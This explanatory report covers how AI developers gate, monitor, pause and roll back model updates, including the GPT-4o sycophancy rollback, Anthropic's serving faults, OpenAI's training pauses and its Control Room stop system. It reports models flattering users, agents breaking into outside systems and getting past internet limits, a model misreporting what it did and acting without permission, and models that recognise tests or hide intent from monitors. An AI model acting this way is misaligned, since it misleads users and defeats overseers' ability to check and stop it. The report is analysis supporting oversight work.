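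A bigger comparison test would probably not have helped. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in these tests, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will do better on a test that measures approval, even if its advice is worse. Adding more users would only have measured that approval more precisely. OpenAI's first statement, copied to its user forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, a user may like being told to quit their job but regret quitting a month later.

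OpenAI watched the release over the weekend, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Changing the prompt first makes sense when that is faster than changing the model, although for a day some users had a third combination, the new model with a corrected prompt.

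Before this, the checks that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) more to track progress than to stop a launch. It then changed its process so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can also block a launch, even when the evidence is indirect or comes from testers' judgement, and even when the comparison test looks good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before release and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a version first.

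OpenAI did not say how strong a doubt has to be to block a release. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of harmful updates and 40 percent of harmless ones, and 5 updates in 100 are harmful. If unease always blocked a release, it would stop 4 of the 5 harmful updates, but also 38 of the 95 harmless ones. Treating unease as a reason to investigate would be more practical. Testers could describe what bothers them, and engineers could write a test for it before anyone decides whether to release the update. In April 2025, that might have led OpenAI to measure sycophancy a week earlier. Outsiders can't tell how likely this was, because OpenAI published neither the testers' comments nor the size of the comparison test.

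### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

A model can also give worse answers without being retrained. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that runs its Claude models on three kinds of computer chip.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Withdrawn or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix began 4 September and reached all platforms by 18 September |
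| A wrong setting corrupted some replies | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| New code triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared traffic among its servers caused the existing fault to send many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

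About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. Some had far more trouble than others because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the one before, so a person sent to the wrong server could keep getting bad answers.

The wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. The compiler fault was harder to find. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words quickly. That bug appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together.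 Switching on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear, and the same question might work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it normally tries changes on a canary first. It says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions and the model usually gets 80 percent right. Its score typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. A fault that makes every answer wrong in 0.8 percent of requests lowers the score by only 0.6 points. A fault that affects 16 percent of requests but spoils only a tenth of the correct answers among them lowers it by 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

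Users noticed the problems before evaluations detected them, but their reports were hard to interpret. Complaints in early August looked like normal variation. Later, the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random decline. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Even after the first rollbacks, user reports led engineers to another affected model, Opus 3. Anthropic added it to the incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, ten minutes before announcing there that the causes were known and that measures against each were in place.

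Anthropic said it would use evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Tests in a separate environment could easily miss a routing fault, because their questions might never pass through the faulty router. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly slower. The exact calculation can slightly change which words the model may output, and Anthropic warned that some users might need to adjust their settings. The postmortem doesn't include a measure of how much worse the affected answers were, so we can't tell how sensitive the new evaluations need to be.

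### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A company may also have to withdraw a product that has passed the company's own checks. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes this to a US government order applying export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they were. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

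Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also attributes the suspension to the directive. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

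The suspension is therefore not evidence of how well Anthropic's tests work. It does show that a company can withdraw a product from one group of users only if it can identify those users. It also shows why customers need a fallback. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer that had already tested its assistant with one of them could have switched that evening.

Fable 5 came back with a new filter. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that it blocks sensitive requests before they reach the model, and that Anthropic warned it might also block some legitimate programming work. A testing group called BridgeMind said its debugging score for Fable 5 fell from 86.2 to 25.9 because the filter passed many tasks to an older model. Nobody had independently verified those figures. But if the parcel company used Fable 5, it would have been wise to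 repeat its own tests in July, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

### When the data themselves are shifting

Some AI products get worse because the world changes. Suppose the parcel company has a model that predicts which deliveries will be late, and a new motorway opens. The patterns the model learned no longer hold, which researchers call concept drift. Retraining the model on recent deliveries can correct this. If the errors instead come from a broken sensor that reports every van as stationary, retraining will teach the model those false readings.

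*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* proposes a rule for choosing what to do:

| What the company sees | Response |
|---|---|
| The data have shifted, enough recent outcomes are known, and accuracy has clearly fallen | Retrain, then test the new model in a canary |
| The data have shifted, but too few outcomes are known or accuracy has hardly fallen | Alert a person and keep the current model |
| The canary does clearly worse than the old model, or the incoming data are corrupted | Roll back |

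By default, "enough" means that the company knows the outcomes for 70 percent of the cases it plans to train on. The new model then handles 20 percent of cases. If it does well enough, it handles all of them for a while, and the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. At the end, the rule looks only at cases where one model was right and the other wrong. If the new model alone was right a times and the old one alone b times, the company adopts the new model only if

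(a − b)/√(a + b) ≥ 1.

With 60 against 40, the result is 2 and the new model stays. With 53 against 47, the result is 0.6 and the old model returns. The test is fairly weak, since a new model that is no better than the old one would still pass about 16 percent of the time.

How soon a company can retrain a model after a rollback depends on the cause. If the data were corrupted, the company must wait until they have been clean for a set number of cases or a long waiting period has ended. If the new model was poor, the wait is shorter, and the company can end it early if accuracy falls sharply. Using one long wait for both could keep a failing model in use even after a faulty sensor has been repaired.

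With the default settings, a full cycle takes 6,390 predictions if the company detects the shift quickly, or more than six days at 1,000 parcels a day. The company makes about 2,690 of those predictions while collecting outcomes for retraining and 3,700 during the two canary stages, including the wait for their outcomes. If conditions change every four days, the company will always adopt a model for conditions that have already passed.

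The researchers tested the rule on 13 sets of recorded data, including electricity prices, weather and flight delays, and compared it with six simpler policies. The rule did not always do as well as the simpler policies, though the researchers had expected it to. When a retraining counted as no more than one wrong prediction, a policy of retraining on a fixed schedule or at every alarm did best on all 13 data sets. Removing the canary improved the rule's results on 11 of them. The rule beat both retraining policies and doing nothing on only four data sets, and only when a retraining counted as a fairly large number of wrong predictions. On one of these, that number had to be between 41 and 1,013.

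Its results were most disappointing on corrupted data, where rollback was meant to help. On flight records with subtle corruption, it rolled back some retrained models but still made about 5 more errors per 100 predictions than a policy that retrained at every alarm. One reason is that it trained on fewer examples, because it started retraining as soon as 70 percent of the outcomes were known. It did avoid needless retraining. Before one artificial shift, it retrained 60 times in 30 runs, compared with 510 times for the other policy.

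Canaries may still be useful for AI models despite these results. The tests counted every error equally, so a canary was marked down for delaying a slightly better model but got no extra credit for stopping a dangerous one. The tests also used small prediction models and outcomes that eventually became known. The parcel company may never learn whether a reply to an angry customer was the best one, so it can't apply the rule to its assistant without another way to measure accuracy.

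### Updates that an agent makes to itself

An AI agent can also propose changes to its own prompt, memory or tools. For example, after a week of conversations with customers, the assistant might suggest a new instruction for handling lost parcels. If it also evaluates the instruction itself, using those same conversations, it will probably approve a change that suits only last week's customers.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* takes each update an agent generates for itself through four states. The update starts as a candidate, which nobody may alter once testing begins. It becomes audit-passed if it does well on fresh cases that were not used to create it. It then runs as a canary, with limited traffic and powers. Only if it also passes this stage does it become committed, which makes it the agent's normal configuration.

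To pass the audit, the update must beat the current version by a set margin on at least one main goal. It also cannot fall more than a set amount below a fixed reference version on any protected ability, such as giving correct refund amounts. An update that breaks a permissions rule fails regardless of its scores. If the evidence is unclear, the current version stays.

The fixed reference guards against gradual decline. The company may eventually need a new reference, so the scheme also tests the new one against the old one. If an update may be at most 2 points worse than its reference on an ability, and each of three earlier changes of reference allowed a loss of 1 point, the agent can be at most 5 points worse than the original on that ability.

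An agent may propose updates for years, and some bad ones would eventually pass by luck. The scheme therefore divides one allowance for error, such as 5 percent, among all future updates. The first update gets 61 percent of it, the second 15 percent and the tenth 0.6 percent. The shares shrink in proportion to 1/j² for the jth update, so their total never exceeds the allowance. But each later update needs more evidence. In one example with three tests, the first update needs about 85,000 test cases per test and the hundredth about 232,000.

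Most of those cases are for checking the evaluator, the program or model that marks the answers. In the same example, a more trusted method, such as human markers, has to score about 68,000 cases per test for the first update. At a minute each, one test would take staff more than 1,100 hours. The parcel company could not justify that much work for a new line in a prompt, so it would have to accept larger errors, limit the number of updates or use goals that a program can check exactly.

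A simulation tested the extra checking in 3,000 campaigns of ten updates each, with about half the updates harmful. When the evaluator overrated updates by enough to make harmful ones look good, a gate that relied on it without the extra checking accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns. The full scheme accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 cases of each kind it also rejected about a third of the good ones. When the cases used to check the evaluator were unrepresentative and made it look more accurate than it was, the full scheme accepted at least one harmful update in every campaign.

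### What remains untested in live use

None of these three proposals has evidence from a live AI product. Qin and colleagues used a simulated robot, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* used recorded data, and the simulation of self-made updates used random numbers with chosen averages instead of an agent. We don't know how often any of the proposals would stop a harmful update to a real assistant, or how many good updates it would delay.

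*Evidence-Governed Adoption* describes a way to compare rules for adopting updates. Researchers would take one series of updates from a working agent, apply several rules to it, and count the harmful updates each rule accepts and the good ones it rejects. They could do most of this offline, without exposing customers to updates they expect to be harmful. The canary stage would still need real customers, and someone would have to follow them long enough to find the ones whose warranty claims failed.

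## How do AI developers decide whether a more capable model may move to the next stage?

The parcel company can bring back its old assistant if the new one disappoints. The developer of the underlying model has a harder decision, because nobody has used such a capable model before, and the model can do damage while running on the developer's own computers, before any customer sees it. OpenAI tried releasing a language model in stages as early as 2019, when publication was the only step it worried about.

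### GPT-2, published in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, then released the others over the next nine months.

| Published in 2019 | Number of weights | Credibility score out of 10 |
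|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The largest version scored only 0.19 higher than the one before it, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the largest version. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of that version's text, and had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

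These measurements were useful, but they don't show that the delay prevented any harm. Misuse of a text generator is hard to notice, and a detector that misses 5 percent would let through 50,000 of every million fake posts. Some researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract attention and stopping outsiders from studying the model. The delay could also work only until someone else built an equivalent model. In August 2019, two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest version, which they had built with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the original more than two months later.

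People still complain that AI companies issue warnings for publicity. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, traces such warnings back to GPT-2. The developer notes that the 2026 warnings came around the time of product launches or share sales, but admits having no proof that anyone timed them that way.

### Why harm can come before release

GPT-2 could only write text, so it was harmless on OpenAI's own machines. Newer models can run code and operate other software, and developers let them practice this during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

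A frontier model now typically goes through four stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers and automatic tests | A sandbox, meaning a closed-off part of the developer's computers |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff | The company's code, messages and internal systems, and often the internet |
| Limited access | Selected customers and outside testers | Whatever those customers connect it to |
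| General release | Anyone who signs up | Whatever anyone connects it to |

Exposure can rise sharply at the second stage, even though no customers are involved. A faulty model could damage the company's code or leak secrets, and if it helps to build the next model, it may pass on its faults. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

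Outsiders mostly see the later stages. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton calculated that between late February and late September 2026, the models Anthropic's staff used were on average about 5 points ahead of its public models on a capability index.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that developers' written policies typically called for tests during training as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in 2025, defines two levels of dangerous ability. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and during development for a model at the Critical level, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

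### OpenAI's gates

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and the review covers the model and the safeguards around it. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how the model behaves. It relies more on the model's behaviour later, when staff and customers have given it wider access. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

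OpenAI also wants a written argument for each large training run. Engineers in other dangerous industries call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, one claim might be that the model can't reach the internet. The evidence might be that OpenAI's own attackers tried to reach it for a month and failed, and the argument would have to explain why the new model is unlikely to do better.

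OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. An AI developer can't assume that a more capable model will have the same weaknesses as the last one, whereas an aircraft maker can reuse much of its safety argument for a slightly larger wing. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. They include keeping unalterable records of what agents do.

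OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards, as described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). Engineers starting a reactor also approach the limit in steps, but they have a formula that predicts the next reading. AI developers have no such formula to predict how often a model will deceive people after ten times as much training, so good behaviour in small runs is weaker evidence about the large one.

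While a run is under way, automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine what the model did. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A harmful run could therefore continue for about an hour. Still, the default is to pause, whereas the Google server upgrade described earlier completes by itself if nobody objects.

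OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. At that rate, a team with a fixed number of machines that could do 100 units of work without monitoring can do about 83 with it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times in the summer and autumn:

| When | What triggered it | What OpenAI stopped | What it did before resuming |
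|---|---|---|---|
| July | The break-in at Hugging Face | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use the internet | Isolated the jobs better and cleared them one by one |
| Summer, announced 18 August | The break-in, and signs that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses, and monitored more of its work |
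| September | A model in training reached an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Cut training off from the internet |

These pauses did not stop all research. In August, some Astra work already met the new security standard and continued, while a significant number of jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI's August announcement does not give a test result that would have extended the two-week pause, so outsiders can't tell whether it ended because a condition was met or because the two weeks were over.

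The September incident showed that the 30-minute rule was not working as intended. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitor detected the behaviour and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the rule covered this run, as it appears to have, they took at least two and a half times as long as it allowed, even including the time to raise an alert. The pause that followed lasted 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November post. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

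In November, OpenAI introduced a central stop control called Control Room. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that every research job gets a number, which the software running the model checks before producing any output. When a person or a monitor stops the job, the software rejects its next request. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds, even if the job's own code is faulty and keeps sending requests. If Control Room breaks down, all requests stop. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

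Control Room would have helped in September only after somebody had decided to stop the run. It shortens the last step from minutes or hours to seconds, but the decision can still take half an hour. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

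OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. This was not the model from the September incident. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it was more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes her reasons.

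Here a gate stopped a model that OpenAI had planned to sell. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this as a normal business decision, because users would not have liked the model. It is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was popular with customers but worried testers, as the GPT-4o update worried some. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. If it repeats the same tests until a version passes, the risk of a false pass grows with each attempt, so it will need some tests that it did not use in the retraining.

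### Anthropic's waiting periods

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By November, Anthropic was slowing down too, though it said no incident had prompted the slowdown.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports the steps that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest part of training, in which a model learns to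 predict text. The company had put off fully deploying one frontier model internally and paused the general release of new ones.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay, while Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and began moving more than 100 others. The company says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number means little unless we know how many were serious and how many remain.

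Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build even better ones. He thinks models can't yet do this without people, but may be able to soon. He compares the wait to a control rod that slows a reactor. The comparison is slightly too favorable, because operators move a control rod in response to a reading, while the wait stays the same whatever the new model turns out to do, unless the agency extends it.

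A 60-day wait delays progress by much less than 60 days at first, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work r times as fast. In a wait of W days, they do as much with the old model as they would have done in W/r days with the new one, so the wait costs them

W × (1 − 1/r) days.

If the new model makes developers 10 percent faster, waiting 60 days to use it sets them back about five and a half days, and waiting 14 days sets them back a little over one. If it makes them twice as fast, they lose 30 days and seven days respectively. Waiting therefore delays them most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when people most need time to study it. The delay recurs with every new generation.

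Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a detailed model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the legal wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. He puts the effect of the pretraining delay at only two or three days because other research continued, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Both sets of figures come from a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland writes for, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's would apply only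 to significantly more capable models.

### Counting days or weighing evidence

Anthropic's 14-day period is based on elapsed time, unlike OpenAI's safety reviews, which depend on evidence. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal posted on the discussion site LessWrong a few weeks before Amodei's announcement, describes a time-based rule in detail.

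Under this proposal, a developer sends an outside auditor a hash of each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during or after training). A hash is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if any weight changes. For a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and later up to 90, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The developer may keep training the model during this wait, but each later checkpoint has its own waiting period. If the rule also stopped training, developers would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example if a newly corrected model were needed to stop a harmful one.

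The rule is simple to enforce because the auditor only has to compare codes and dates. It also fixes a minimum testing time, so a manager couldn't shorten testing to launch earlier. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which relays a 2025 Financial Times report, says that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4.

But a fixed waiting period also lets a bad model through once it ends. An evidence-based gate can stop the model for as long as the problem lasts, provided the people who judge the evidence are willing to say no. They may disagree about what the evidence means, and every day they hesitate costs the company money. Lifland thinks such disputes are unavoidable while the science of measuring these risks is so weak. He would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research, because that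 doesn't require anyone to agree on whether a model is safe.

Neither kind of gate reveals a fault that takes longer to appear than the test lasts. Suppose a model starts to ignore its instructions after 20 days on one project. Running 1,000 copies at once helps testers find rare faults, but it would not reveal this one during a 14-day wait, because no copy would have worked for more than 14 days. The LessWrong proposal would therefore lengthen the wait over time, since more capable models may have problems that involve memory, long tasks or many agents working together. It makes sense to combine the two rules by setting a minimum number of days, followed by a review that can extend the wait.

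People also disagree about when the waiting period should start. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument for starting it when the public gets the model. Patel reasons that using a model to build the next one is riskier than selling it, so a company that isn't confident enough to sell a model shouldn't use it that way. Brinton would go further and bar companies from using unreleased models in their research.

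This would give outsiders time to find faults that the company missed. However, a model's safety can depend on how it is used. A model that explains how to make a dangerous virus may be too risky to sell to millions of strangers but acceptable for 50 vetted engineers who are improving computer chips. The rule would also push companies to release models earlier, because their own research would depend on the release.

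### When a model recognises the test

Developers who rely on tests to decide whether a model may advance are assuming that it will behave the same way afterwards. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task out of 100. If it behaves the same way in tests, 300 tests have a 95 percent chance of revealing the problem. But if it recognises 90 percent of the tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, it misbehaves in only one test out of 1,000, and the chance falls to 26 percent.

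The 300 tests provide only as much evidence as 30 would. By the rule of three, a clean result would rule out a failure rate above about 10 percent, rather than 1 percent. If the model recognises every test, a clean result provides no evidence about how it behaves on real tasks, however many tests the developer runs.

This can happen even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Training rewards it for doing well on tasks that look like tests, so it may learn to be careful when a task looks like one. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee but speaks for himself, is more worried. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that today's methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that a model punished for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly.

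OpenAI's September guidelines call on developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set a level at which this blocks a run. This is hard to measure. Researchers can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers and look for remarks that the task seems artificial, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes an earlier OpenAI finding that monitoring "can cause a model to hide its intent." The guidelines therefore say that the programs that score a model in training should not see its reasoning, so that training doesn't reward reasoning that merely looks innocent.

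More realistic tests help too. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded incidents as well as simulated ones, and that Anthropic has criticised single-question tests. The most realistic evidence comes from real work, such as the first weeks of internal deployment, but by then a bad model can already do harm. A developer can reduce that danger by first giving the model to a few staff, limiting what it can access and monitoring it closely, much like a canary release of ordinary software.

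### Can one company wait while others continue?

A company that pauses may fall behind one that doesn't. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic argued before its own delay that a pause by a single laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, because rivals would overtake it. In an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the gap between leading American companies is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

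OpenAI's rules make some allowance for this pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that since 2025 the company has been able to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't rise. Any developer could use a rival's release to justify the same change, so such exceptions could weaken every developer's gates at once.

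Google appears to have kept up its pace of releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a page on a political website, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. That is not a strong source, and frequent releases don't show that Google skipped any checks. Google tests its models with automatic assessments, and specialist teams try to break the models' safeguards. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

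InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes how Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. They want common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and they would raise the limits as safety methods improve. Each time a model is about to cross a set level of ability, its developer would have to prove that its safeguards are good enough. If everyone followed the same standards, a careful company would not fall behind less careful competitors.

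They suggest measuring ability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the right next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them. The essay sets no numerical limit and leaves open who would enforce one. OpenAI said the international standards it proposed separately would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

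Others think these steps are far too small. Lifland would pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland doubts that they can. The two disagree mainly about how close anyone is to controlling a superintelligent system, and no test of today's models can settle that.

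### Who checks the company?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm its delay. The company set the original date, will decide when its safety work is good enough, and draws the line between research on abilities and research on safety. Amodei himself says that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. One piece of outside support is that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its sale of shares in October, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

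Outsiders could check the 14-day wait if Anthropic kept a log of every job that used a new model and let an auditor read it. A system like Control Room, which gives each research job a number, could produce such a log.

Both companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. The finding helps explain why a speed limit might matter, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's gates work. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

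Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests or internal use have shown models doing so, and whether monitors would detect it. OpenAI may remove confidential details from Apollo's reports but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Thezvi argues that this arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

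Amodei proposes to address self-policing with a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or deploy one internally, and would let the government block either step. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that nobody has explained who would control officials with that much power. He and others also say the rules would suit large firms. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government tests and a 90-day wait, while a newcomer may not be able to.

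Amodei wants a clear legal procedure for any decision to block a model, and would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. Lifland expects bitter disputes anyway, but would rather have the government make these decisions than companies that profit from going ahead. Proposals have varied in how much power they give officials. Tech Trenches reports that, under a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in October, officials could have halted a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed an immediate threat of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The government therefore couldn't have stopped a model merely because its tests were unconvincing.

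### Published weights cannot be recalled

The last gate differs when a developer publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes this from offering access through an API, which lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers. With an API, the developer can add a filter, restore an older version or close the service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

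A model's weights are a file that anyone who downloads it can copy. The copies still work if the developer deletes the original, and there is no list of who has them. People can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards, and a later correction works only for people who choose to install it. If someone finds a serious fault after the model has been downloaded, the developer can warn users but can't make them stop using it.

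OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 let it hold back the versions it hadn't yet published, but not withdraw those it had. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can learn more by offering the model through an API for several months and studying how people misuse it. It can then publish the weights only if the results are good. But an API with filters doesn't show what people will do once they can remove the filters, so testers also have to try the model without them.

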